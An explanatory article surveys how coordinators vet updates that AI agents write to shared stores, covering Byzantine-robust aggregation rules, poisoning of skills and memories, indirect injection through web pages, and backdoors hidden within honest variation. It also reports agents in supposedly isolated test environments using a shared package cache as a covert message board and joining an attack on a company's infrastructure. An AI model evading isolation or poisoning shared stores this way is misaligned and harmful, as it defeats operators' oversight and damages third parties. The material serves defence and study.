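# Vetting updates from autonomous agents that write to shared state

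## What agents share, and how a shared store can be abused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Agents learn things as they work, such as which date format a database rejects or which order of steps saves an hour. A shared store is any place where several agents write such knowledge and read what the others wrote. It may hold a model's weights, a memory of notes, a library of skills (reusable packages of instructions, often with scripts), a set of rules or a code repository. An update is a proposed change to the store. The contributor is the agent that sends the update, or that agent's owner. The coordinator is the server, program or agent that checks updates and merges them.

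Vetting updates is a familiar problem when the updates are lists of numbers, because a server can average them and limit how far any one contributor moves the result. Much of what agents share today is text, rules or code, which nobody can average, and it is far from clear which of the established defences still work for these updates.

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of several banks whose agents verify the identity of new customers. Each agent talks to applicants, calls tools that recognise documents and search official registries, then passes the application, fails it or hands it to a human reviewer. Banks may share lessons, but not customer records or conversation logs. One bank's agent notices that applications fail when a name is transliterated differently in the document and the registry, and that normalising the spelling before the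 lookup fixes this. Another finds that three wrong one-time codes lock an applicant's account for 30 minutes, so an agent should escalate instead of trying again. Other banks could use both lessons, but they cannot see the records the lessons came from.

Agents already work through shared stores. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on 45 agents that hunted for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They coordinated on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on each submission. Together they found 266 vulnerabilities. In other runs, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game in a common code repository. Swarms of 80 running on two older models opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed code changes) but merged very few, often because the changes conflicted.

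One company ran all of those agents. Stores shared by agents with different owners are newer and smaller. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) present Cairn, a public service where agents rate the tools and data sources they have used. Its live corpus held 933 ratings of 218 tools and sources when they tested it. They observe that almost all agent memory still belongs to a single agent or organisation.

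Some shared stores are unplanned, so an operator who lists only those labeled "shared memory" will miss some. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a simple table of names and values, which the prompt described to each agent as its own workspace. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both agents reached the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs, because they read each other's entries. When the researchers made the tables truly private, both agents succeeded in 0 of 50 runs in each version. The same paper describes an incident of July 2026, in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared package cache as a message board. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, of which about 700 joined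 an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The path of an update

An update goes through five steps between the agent that had an experience and the agent that later acts on it, and at each step the other parties have to trust someone.

1. Propose: the contributor turns private experience into an update. Other banks trust it to report what it really saw, and its customers trust it to leave their data out.
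2. Check: the coordinator tests the update and admits or rejects it. Readers trust the coordinator, along with any reviewers it calls in, to run a test that means something.
3. Merge: the coordinator combines the update with what the store already holds. Contributors trust it not to distort or drop their work.
4. Serve: the operator of the store delivers entries on request. Readers trust the operator to send the current, unaltered version, and contributors trust it to send entries only to agents with a right to see them.
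5. Read: the receiving agent takes the entry in and acts on it. Its owner trusts the agent to judge whether the entry fits the case at hand.

*Federated Agent Optimization* reduces this path to three operations: a local update, an aggregation and a local adaptation. Under its rule for contributors, a bank uploads a pattern only if a minimum number of its own cases show it, and only after removing identifiers or adding noise. This keeps a careful bank from publishing a fluke or a single customer's story, but it doesn't stop a dishonest bank from doing so, because the bank counts the cases itself, using records that no one else may see.

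Merging also works differently when the updates are text. A language model groups similar notes, deletes duplicates, rewrites overlapping notes as one, and ranks the results by usefulness or number of contributors. This makes the coordinator an agent that reads untrusted text, with the same weaknesses as any other such agent. As a last defence, the receiving bank can test an entry on held-out tasks before adopting it.

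*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing and forgetting. Forgetting has no counterpart among the five steps. It is hard because, by the time someone deletes a bad entry, agents may have summarised it, drawn lessons from it or copied it to other stores, and those derivatives remain. Reading can also lead back to proposing, when an agent writes a new note based on an old one.

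### From averaged weights to typed updates

The best-understood version of this path is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without collecting it on a server. In each round the server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server takes a weighted average. With all $K$ contributors taking part, the rule, federated averaging, is

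$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of weights that contributor $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over all contributors. A bank with 9,000 of the federation's 10,000 cases has nine tenths of the influence on the combined weights. The coordinator cannot count the cases because they never leave the bank.

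Averaging works here because the models start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the result performed badly. When both had started from the same weights, the average beat either model on the full training set. A common starting point gives each position in the list of weights roughly the same meaning for every contributor, so it makes sense to average them. Two notes about transliteration have no such positions, so they can't be averaged this way. The 2016 paper also leaves a good deal open to abuse. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the server needs "some trust" and treat clients that send corrupted updates as beyond the paper's scope.

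Agents have more to share than weights. *Federated Agent Optimization* therefore defines a typed update, with a separate block for each component of an agent:

$$u_k = (u_k^{\text{policy}},\ u_k^{\text{memory}},\ u_k^{\text{tools}},\ u_k^{\text{reward}},\ u_k^{\text{knowledge}})$$

Here $u_k$ is the update that contributor $k$ sends. Its blocks stand for policy (how the agent chooses its actions), memory, tools, reward (how it judges whether a task went well) and structured knowledge. Each block may be a vector of numbers, a text, or a structure such as a graph or a set of rules. Any block may be empty, and the contributor sends nothing outside the blocks.

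| Block | What a bank might send | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changes to model weights, or a better prompt | Vector or text |
| Memory | Advice to normalise name spellings before a registry lookup | Text |
| Tools | Notes on using the registry tool, with counts of calls and successes | Text and numbers |
| Reward | A criterion that marks a dialogue as non-compliant if the agent reveals which field failed the check | Text, or the weights of an evaluator |
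| Structured knowledge | The 30-minute lockout rule; a four-step skill for verifying a business licence; a statement that one bank's "beneficial owner" is another's "ultimate controlling person" | Structure |

Federated averaging is the special case in which the policy block holds a change in weights and the other four are empty. Filling the others has practical advantages. Weight sharing requires open weights and a common architecture, whereas banks that rent different closed models can still exchange notes and skills. Text also usually takes less bandwidth. In one system, a set of adapters (small add-on weight matrices) took about 76 megabytes per round, while in another, skill changes took 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes over a complete run. With text, however, the coordinator can't do the arithmetic that the numerical defences depend on. Tool counts can still be added up, even when they are sent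 alongside text.

### Poisoning, free-riding and inference

Poisoning means sending updates that make the agents reading the store behave wrongly. Suppose a contributor proposes a tidier version of the licence-checking skill that no longer compares the applicant with the registered legal representative. Every bank whose agent loads it will pass applications that it should escalate. The attack works because agents follow what they load. *Federated Agent Optimization* describes a shared tool description as an instruction to every agent that reads it. Public registries of skills have the same weakness. A poisoned skill also reaches agents undiluted, whereas a poisoned vector is averaged with everyone else's.

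Free-riding means taking the benefit of the store while contributing nothing of value. A bank might download every lesson and send back only reworded copies of notes that the store already holds. Its motive need not be malicious. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists a lack of data, privacy concerns and insufficient computing power among the reasons for free-riding. A bank's upload also mainly helps its competitors and exposes something of its own business, which gives it an incentive to hold back. In the numerical setting, *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proved that a contributor can succeed by returning the shared model unchanged. Checks for abnormal updates miss this because the returned copy is identical to the shared model. Some free-riders are harder to spot because they once contributed. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection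 in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) distinguishes those who never train from those who train honestly in early rounds and then stop, possibly only intermittently. Free-riding is somewhat self-limiting, because if most contributors did it, the model would hardly improve and there would be little to gain.

In an inference attack, the attacker works out a contributor's private data from its updates or from the store. A rival bank might learn from a carelessly written note that a particular company had applied for an account and failed the check. Numerical updates also leak private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words a person typed. Usually an attacker has to calculate the data from a vector, whereas text can contain it word for word. Lin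 and colleagues distinguish extraction, which recovers records the attacker did not know, from membership inference, which only establishes whether a known record is in the memory. Membership inference can still harm a bank, since it may reveal who its customers are. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because an abstract business rule can itself be a trade secret.

### Who sends a bad update

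Much of the theory makes no assumption about why a contributor misbehaves. A Byzantine contributor may send anything at all, through malice or fault, possibly in concert with others. The name comes from a parable about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are unreliable. A defence that holds against such contributors works against both a saboteur and a corrupted disk, but the guarantee usually lasts only while the bad contributors stay below some share of the total.

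In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many contributors to gain votes, weight or reward, which undermines that assumption. A bank that wanted a false rule to look well supported could enrol twenty agents under different names and have each report the same pattern. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a logically centralised authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Banks hold licences, so a regulator can vouch for each of them. An open store has to set its own controls on who can contribute. Cairn lets anyone read but requires a key to write, so its protection depends on how carefully the operator hands out keys.

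The right response to a bad update depends on the contributor's motive. Shutting the contributor out is the remedy for a malicious owner, but not for an honest agent that has picked up somebody else's falsehood. For example, a bank's agent might research an applicant on the web, read a page that an attacker wrote for such agents, and record its contents as a lesson. Lin and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, in which the attacker never deals with the agent directly. Checking the sender's identity would not expose the problem, because the update comes from a real bank and carries its genuine signature. Provenance, the record of who wrote an entry and from what source, would help, provided it reaches back to the page.

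An honest agent can also be wrong, or can store a rule that holds only in some settings. The lockout rule may be true of one bank's codes but not another's. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such local conventions affect later tasks. In one case, a user of an agent that queries hospital records explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets a count of 2 when the right answer is 0. Across two hospital datasets and a workplace-chat setting, stored conventions changed 57 to 71 percent of later results on tasks that the agent had solved correctly without them. The researchers chose conventions that could mislead, paired them with related tasks, and used GPT-4o, now an old model. The figures therefore describe how often a misfitting note does damage once a related task comes up, not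 how common such notes are.

Honest mistakes can also be correlated. In one of Anthropic's game-building runs, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave their code branch the same name without being told to. If the agents of twenty banks run on one model, the coordinator can receive the same misreading of a registry entry from all twenty, even though each is a real and well-meaning contributor.

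## Robust averaging of numerical updates

When updates are lists of numbers (vectors), a coordinator can limit the harm from Byzantine contributors without identifying them. It replaces the average with a rule that keeps a few extreme vectors from moving the result far. Below, $n$ is the number of contributors, $f$ the number of Byzantine ones, $d$ the number of entries in each vector, and $x_i$ the vector from contributor $i$. A vector may hold changes to a model's weights, or a gradient, which lists how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight.

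### Why the mean fails

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one bad contributor can make any weighted sum come out as any vector it likes. Suppose the coordinator computes $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with fixed, non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and contributor $n$ wants the result to be $U$. It sends

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

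and everyone else's contribution cancels. To hit $U$ exactly the attacker must know the other vectors, but a very large vector does plenty of damage without that knowledge. Federated averaging is a weighted sum of this kind, and a bank that overstates its number of cases can do the same harm with a less extreme vector.

If five honest banks send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single weight, the mean is 1.04. If two attackers join and both send 10, the mean rises to 3.6. If they each send 10,000, it rises to about 2,858.

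### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest repair treats each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values for a weight and takes the middle one. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ smallest and $f$ largest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{x \in X_j} x$$

where $X_j$ holds the values for weight $j$ that survive the cut. With both attackers at 10, the median of the seven values is 1.1. Cutting two from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the trimmed mean is also 1.1. Neither result changes if the attackers send 10,000. As long as fewer than half the values are bad, the median lies between two honest values, and the same holds for the median of scores that several agents give to a piece of text.

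Both rules are cheap. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) also showed that the trimmed mean learns about as well as any rule can when all contributors draw on the same kind of data. With $m$ examples per contributor and a bad share $\alpha = f/n$, its error is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The term on the right is the ordinary error of learning from $nm$ examples. The term on the left is the price of the attackers, and it shrinks as $m$ grows because honest contributors with more data agree more closely. The median pays an extra $1/m$ but needs weaker assumptions.

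However, small errors in every weight add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, without strong assumptions about how honest updates are distributed, these rules can be worse than the best achievable ones by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a model with a million weights, that factor is 1,000.

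The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

$$\text{GM} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - x_i \rVert$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the vectors, so every vector pulls on it with the same strength, however far away it is. The ordinary mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so more distant vectors pull on it harder. With a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With many weights, it has no closed formula, so the coordinator has to approximate it step by step.

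### Krum and Bulyan

Another approach is to pick one of the submitted vectors. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious rule, which is to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends a vector so remote that it shifts the average of all the vectors, and the other sends a vector at that shifted average.

Their own rule, Krum, avoids this by ignoring remote vectors. Each vector gets a score

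$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum covers only the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $x_i$. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. In the example each value has three neighbours that count. The two values of 1.0 each score 0.02, while an attacker at 10 scores about 157, so Krum returns 1.0.

The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$ and honest vectors that vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of the rule to raise the tolerance to any $f$ below $n/2$. Krum compares every pair of vectors, which is slow when there are many contributors, and it discards every vector except the one it selects. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors instead.

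In a large model, a distance check can also miss a large change to a single weight. If honest vectors differ by about $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights, two of them are typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An attacker can therefore copy an honest-looking vector, shift one weight by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and still be no farther from the other vectors than they are from each other. With a million weights, that shift is about a thousand times the normal variation. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack that exploits this leeway and proposed a defence, Bulyan, which they proved reduces it to order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

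Bulyan combines the two families of rules. In the procedure described in *FedGraM* (2025), the coordinator repeatedly runs a rule such as Krum, each time moving the chosen vector into a selection, until the selection holds $n-2f$ vectors. For each weight, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. This averaging excludes an absurd entry even if the vector containing it was selected. Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers, however, because it requires $n \geq 4f+3$, so it takes seven banks to withstand one attacker and eleven to withstand two.

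### Clipping and trusted references

The coordinator can also keep every vector and cap its influence. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed clipping around a reference $v$, such as the previous round's result:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\Big)$$

The rule counts a vector in full if it is within distance $\tau$ of the reference $v$, and otherwise shortens its difference from $v$ to length $\tau$, so no contributor can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one pass. With $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the two attackers at 10 move the example's result only to about 1.09. If $\tau$ is too small, honest updates make slower progress, and if the reference has already drifted, clipping keeps the result near the wrong value.

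FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets its reference from outside the group. The coordinator keeps a small clean dataset and trains on it each round to produce its own update $x_0$. It then weights each contributor by the direction of its update:

$$w_i = \max\big(0, \cos(x_i, x_0)\big), \qquad \text{result} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \frac{\lVert x_0 \rVert}{\lVert x_i \rVert}\, x_i$$

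The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Vectors at right angles or beyond have a cosine of 0 or less and get no weight. The rule also rescales every vector to the length of the coordinator's own, so a contributor gains no influence by sending a larger one. But the coordinator needs trustworthy data that resembles what the contributors hold. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, point out that such samples can raise the same privacy concern that kept the data apart. A bank consortium, for example, would have to find or invent customer records that every member agreed to let the coordinator hold.

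| Rule | Bad contributors it tolerates | Out of 50 | Approximate cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 | $nd$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | 24 | $nd$ |
| Trimmed mean | $f < n/2$ | 24 | $nd\log n$ |
| Geometric median | $f < n/2$ | 24 | $nd + d/\epsilon^2$ for precision $\epsilon$ |
| Krum | $2f+2 < n$ | 23 | $n^2(d+\log n)$ |
| Bulyan with Krum | $4f+3 \leq n$ | 11 | $n^2d$, if the coordinator stores the distances |
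| Clipping | No fixed count; each moves a pass by at most $\tau/n$ | – | $nd$ per pass |
| FLTrust | No fixed count; depends on the clean data | – | $nd$, plus the coordinator's own training |

All the rules below the first row need more than the sum of the update vectors, so schemes that hide individual updates from the coordinator need extra mechanisms to run them.

### Attacks that stay within honest variation

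An attacker who knows about trimming has no reason to send 10. Suppose both attackers send 0.9, a value that one honest bank also sent. Cutting two values from each end now removes two of the three 0.9s at the bottom and the honest 1.1 and 1.2 at the top. The remaining values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of about 0.97, against an honest mean of 1.04. The plain mean would have been 1.0, so trimming gives a slightly worse result than no defence. Krum is even further off, returning 0.9, because the three values at 0.9 are so close together that each scores only 0.01.

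A bias as small as 0.07 can accumulate, because training takes many rounds and the attackers can push in the same direction in each. After 100 rounds like the one in the example, the weight would be about 7 below where the honest banks would have taken it. In practice the drift is usually smaller, because honest gradients counteract it as the model's error grows.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far from the mean such attackers can place their values. With 24 attackers among 50 contributors, the attackers' shared value becomes the median if two honest values lie beyond it. If honest values follow a bell curve, the attackers can expect this to happen when their value is about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. They do not need to see anyone else's data, because a large enough group can estimate the mean and spread from its own. The same attack also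 got past Krum, because a modest shift in every weight leaves a vector closer to the centre than many honest ones, and past Bulyan, which combines Krum and the median. In the paper's experiments, 20 percent of contributors were enough to cut a classifier's accuracy by 50 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers do even better when they know which rule the coordinator uses. Its attacks were tailored to particular rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and substantially raised the error of models that those rules should have protected. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example of a rule failing outright. Three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, an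 honest value that points the wrong way, so the coordinator takes a step that increases the model's error. This can happen whenever honest contributors disagree about the direction, as they often do late in training, when the true gradient is small relative to the noise.

These experiments are old and used small models, but the weakness they exposed remains. Later researchers use the 2019 attack as a standard test.

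Attackers can also use the undetectable range to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Baruch and colleagues searched the undetectable range for changes that would plant a backdoor, and succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on normal inputs did not suffer, so a coordinator monitoring test accuracy would not notice the attack. Robust averaging gives limited help because it measures how far an update lies from the others, and a backdoor may need only a few small changes in the right weights. Much of the theory does not address backdoors. Chen and colleagues, for example, restrict their analysis to attacks on overall performance.

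### What no rule can do

If ten banks send 1 and ten send 5, either group could be the honest one, and no calculation on the twenty numbers can show which. This is why every guarantee for rules that use only the submitted vectors requires fewer than half of the participants to be dishonest. FLTrust avoids this limit by also using clean data held by the coordinator. If those data give 1.1, they break the tie in favour of the banks that sent 1, but the defence then depends on the data being reliable.

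Below one half, a rule can still be more or less accurate. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave a definition that covers most of the rules above. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

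where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the group. The coordinator does not know which group is honest, so the condition has to hold for all of them. It says that the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among the honest vectors. If the honest vectors are identical, the rule must return exactly that vector. The more they differ, the more error the definition allows.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. In an example with seven contributors and $f=2$, five send 0 and two send 1. The five that send 0 may be the honest group, and because their variance would be zero, the rule must return 0. But the honest group may instead be the two that send 1 and three of those that send 0. Its mean would then be 0.4 and its variance 0.24, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance and equals $f/(n-2f)$. As $f$ approaches half of $n$, this lower bound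 grows without limit.

The two banks that sent 1 in this example might simply have unusual customers. A bank that serves mostly new immigrants will see more transliterated names than one that serves a farming town, and its honest update will look like an outlier. Allouah and colleagues measure such differences with a number $G$, where $G^2$ bounds the average squared distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest mean. After $T$ rounds of training with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the squared length of the honest gradient, which would be zero at a perfectly trained model, is at most

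$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\Delta}{T}$$

Here $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change, and $\Delta$ is how far the starting model's error is above the lowest possible error. More rounds shrink only the term on the right. Every algorithm, not just this one, has an error of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ in the worst case.

Differing data also lower the number of attackers that a group can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, allowed disagreement between honest contributors to grow with the steepness of the shared error, at a rate $B$. The tolerable share of attackers then falls from one half to

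$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Twenty banks can withstand nine attackers among them when $B = 0$, but only six when $B = 1$. In an extreme test on MNIST, each honest contributor held images of a single digit. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the group, even with the improvement described next. A consortium that plans to withstand any number of attackers under half is therefore relying on a limit that assumes contributors hold similar data.

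### Making honest contributors look more alike

If differences among honest contributors' updates make malicious ones harder to detect, one remedy is to reduce those differences before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a way to do this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). The coordinator shuffles the contributors, splits them into small buckets, averages the updates within each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. Averages of honest updates differ less than the updates themselves, but a single attacker can corrupt the average of a whole bucket. If four of twenty contributors are attackers and each bucket holds two contributors, up to four of the ten averages may be corrupted, so the share of bad inputs to the robust rule can rise from 20 percent to 40 percent.

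*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing, a version without the shuffle. It replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, itself included, and then applies an ordinary rule. This lowers the rule's $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With mixing, rules such as Krum and the median achieve the best possible order for $\kappa$, which they do not achieve alone. The method takes about as much computation as Krum, since the coordinator again compares all pairs of vectors.

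Allouah and colleagues compared the two remedies on MNIST with four attackers among 17 contributors whose data differed strongly. They tested five kinds of attack, one at a time. Without attackers, the model reached 98 percent accuracy. The worst result for each defence is listed below.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
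| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Guessing among ten digits scores 10 percent, so Krum alone gave no protection against its worst attack. The worst case matters because attackers choose their method. The geometric median alone scored 92 percent against the attack of Baruch and colleagues, better than with mixing, so someone who tested only that attack would have chosen to leave mixing out. Even the best figure in the table is 19 points below the result without attackers, although the task is among the easiest in machine learning.

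Momentum deals with noise over time. In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues had each contributor send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient in round $t$ and $\beta$ is often 0.9. Random noise from one round to the next largely cancels; at $\beta = 0.9$ its standard deviation falls to about 23 percent of the original. An attacker who pushes steadily in one direction gets no such cancellation and has to hide within a narrower spread. Momentum cannot remove lasting differences, though. A bank with unusual customers has them every round, and its running average stays just as far from the others.

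### Guessing the number of attackers

Trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and mixing all require the coordinator to set $f$ in advance, but it doesn't know the true number of attackers. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when it uses a guess, $\hat{f}$. If the guess is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. In the seven-bank example, if the coordinator expects one attacker, it trims one value from each end, which leaves one of the two 10s in place and gives an average of 2.86. If the attackers had each sent a million instead, the average would have been about 200,000.

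Guessing too high is safer but not free. For $\hat{f} \geq f$, the smallest achievable $\kappa$ is of order

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n-f-\hat{f}}$$

With twenty banks and two attackers, a correct guess gives $\kappa = 0.125$ and a guess of eight gives 0.8. Since $\kappa$ multiplies a squared error, the error itself grows about two and a half times. The increase comes from discarding honest outliers, which happens even when nobody is attacking. A moderately pessimistic guess seems sensible for a store with vetted members. In an open store, a Sybil attack can push the number of bad contributors past any $\hat{f}$ the coordinator chooses.

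In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) let the coordinator learn how much weight to give each contributor's update. The weights must add up to one, none may exceed a cap, and only a set number may be nonzero. In each round the coordinator builds a tentative model with the current weights and sends it to the contributors. They return their errors and gradients on that model, and the coordinator moves weight towards those whose updates reduce the combined error. Honest contributors can end up with unequal weights, which helps when only a few of them hold a certain kind of data.

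In tests with 200 contributors, 40 percent of them malicious, the method reached 70.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers trained on false labels. The best rival, Bulyan, reached 62.2 percent, although its guarantee covers only cases where up to a quarter of contributors are malicious. When attackers reversed their gradients and contributors' data differed more, the method led by 3 points, and it only matched the strongest rivals against the attack of Baruch and colleagues. It needs two exchanges per round, and its guarantee assumes an honest majority. The learned weights settled within about 20 rounds, so a contributor that behaved well for that long and then attacked would be a harder test than one that attacked from the start.

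### Adapters for language models

Agents built on open-weight language models can share adapters, which leave the model's original weights unchanged. Adapters are numbers, so everything above applies in principle, but the way they are stored can make averaging and distance checks fail. The usual kind, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, up to a scaling factor. Different pairs can give the same product. If one bank sends $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another sends $B = -1$ and $A = -1$, both propose a change of 1. Averaging the factors separately gives $B = 0$ and $A = 0$, so the combined change is 0. A distance check on the factors would also treat the two banks as far apart, even though they propose the same change.

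In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply an adapter's factors together before judging it, but they still average the factors rather than the products. Their coordinator links each update to a group of its nearest neighbours and trains a small neural network to reconstruct these links. It gives less weight in the average to updates that fit the pattern badly or depart from the same contributor's earlier behaviour, but it doesn't exclude any contributor entirely.

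The experiments tested the method on two small models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 1.2 billion, which learned to sort news articles and online questions by topic. They compared it with Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of contributors whose updates keep pointing the same way.

| Accuracy under attack | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | FLTrust | Li and colleagues |
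|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen-2.5 | 85.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| News, Llama-3.2 | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Questions, Qwen-2.5 | 54.1% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 61.1% |
| Questions, Llama-3.2 | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 66.5% |

The lead over the best rival is about one point in each row, so the older rules also work reasonably well for adapters on these tasks. But sorting texts into four or ten topics is very different from what agents do, and average accuracy would not reveal a backdoor or a single planted falsehood. FoolsGold performs well here, but it poses a particular risk for agents because it assumes that contributors who persistently agree are colluding. Honest agents that run on the same model and handle similar cases may agree just as persistently.

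Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, shrink the update itself. The coordinator and contributors use a shared random seed to generate the same few directions $z$ in the space of weights. Each contributor nudges the model a small distance $\mu$ both ways along a direction and reports one number, the scaled difference in its error $F$:

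$$g = d\,\frac{F(w+\mu z) - F(w-\mu z)}{2\mu}$$

where $w$ is the current model. The coordinator combines these numbers with the trimmed mean or Krum, with or without mixing, and moves the model along the shared directions. Random directions roughly preserve the distances between full gradients, so the robust rules keep most of their force. Egger and colleagues used this to tune RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on three tasks, and report accuracy comparable to methods that send whole gradients. An attacker can no longer push the model along a direction of its own choosing in any one round, but it can still lie about every number it sends, and the method still requires that fewer than half the contributors do so.

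## Which defences still work when updates are text, rules or code

Robust averaging treats every honest update as a noisy measurement of the same thing. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, study rules such as Krum as ways of estimating a mean when some of the inputs come from adversaries. This only helps a shared store if four conditions hold:

1. Distance has a meaning. Two updates that lie close together affect their readers in similar ways.
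2. An average has a meaning. A point between two good updates is also a good update.
3. Many contributors report on the same quantity, so honest reports can outnumber bad ones.
4. The coordinator can cap how much a single update changes.

Vectors of weight changes meet these conditions fairly well, though not perfectly. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median can fall between them at a point that suits no contributor, and Krum can select an attacker's update positioned in the middle. Notes, rules, skills and code meet all four conditions much less well.

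### A small edit can reverse an instruction

A coordinator can turn text into numbers by using an encoder model, which assigns each passage a vector called an embedding. Passages with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 1. The coordinator could then run an outlier test on these vectors.

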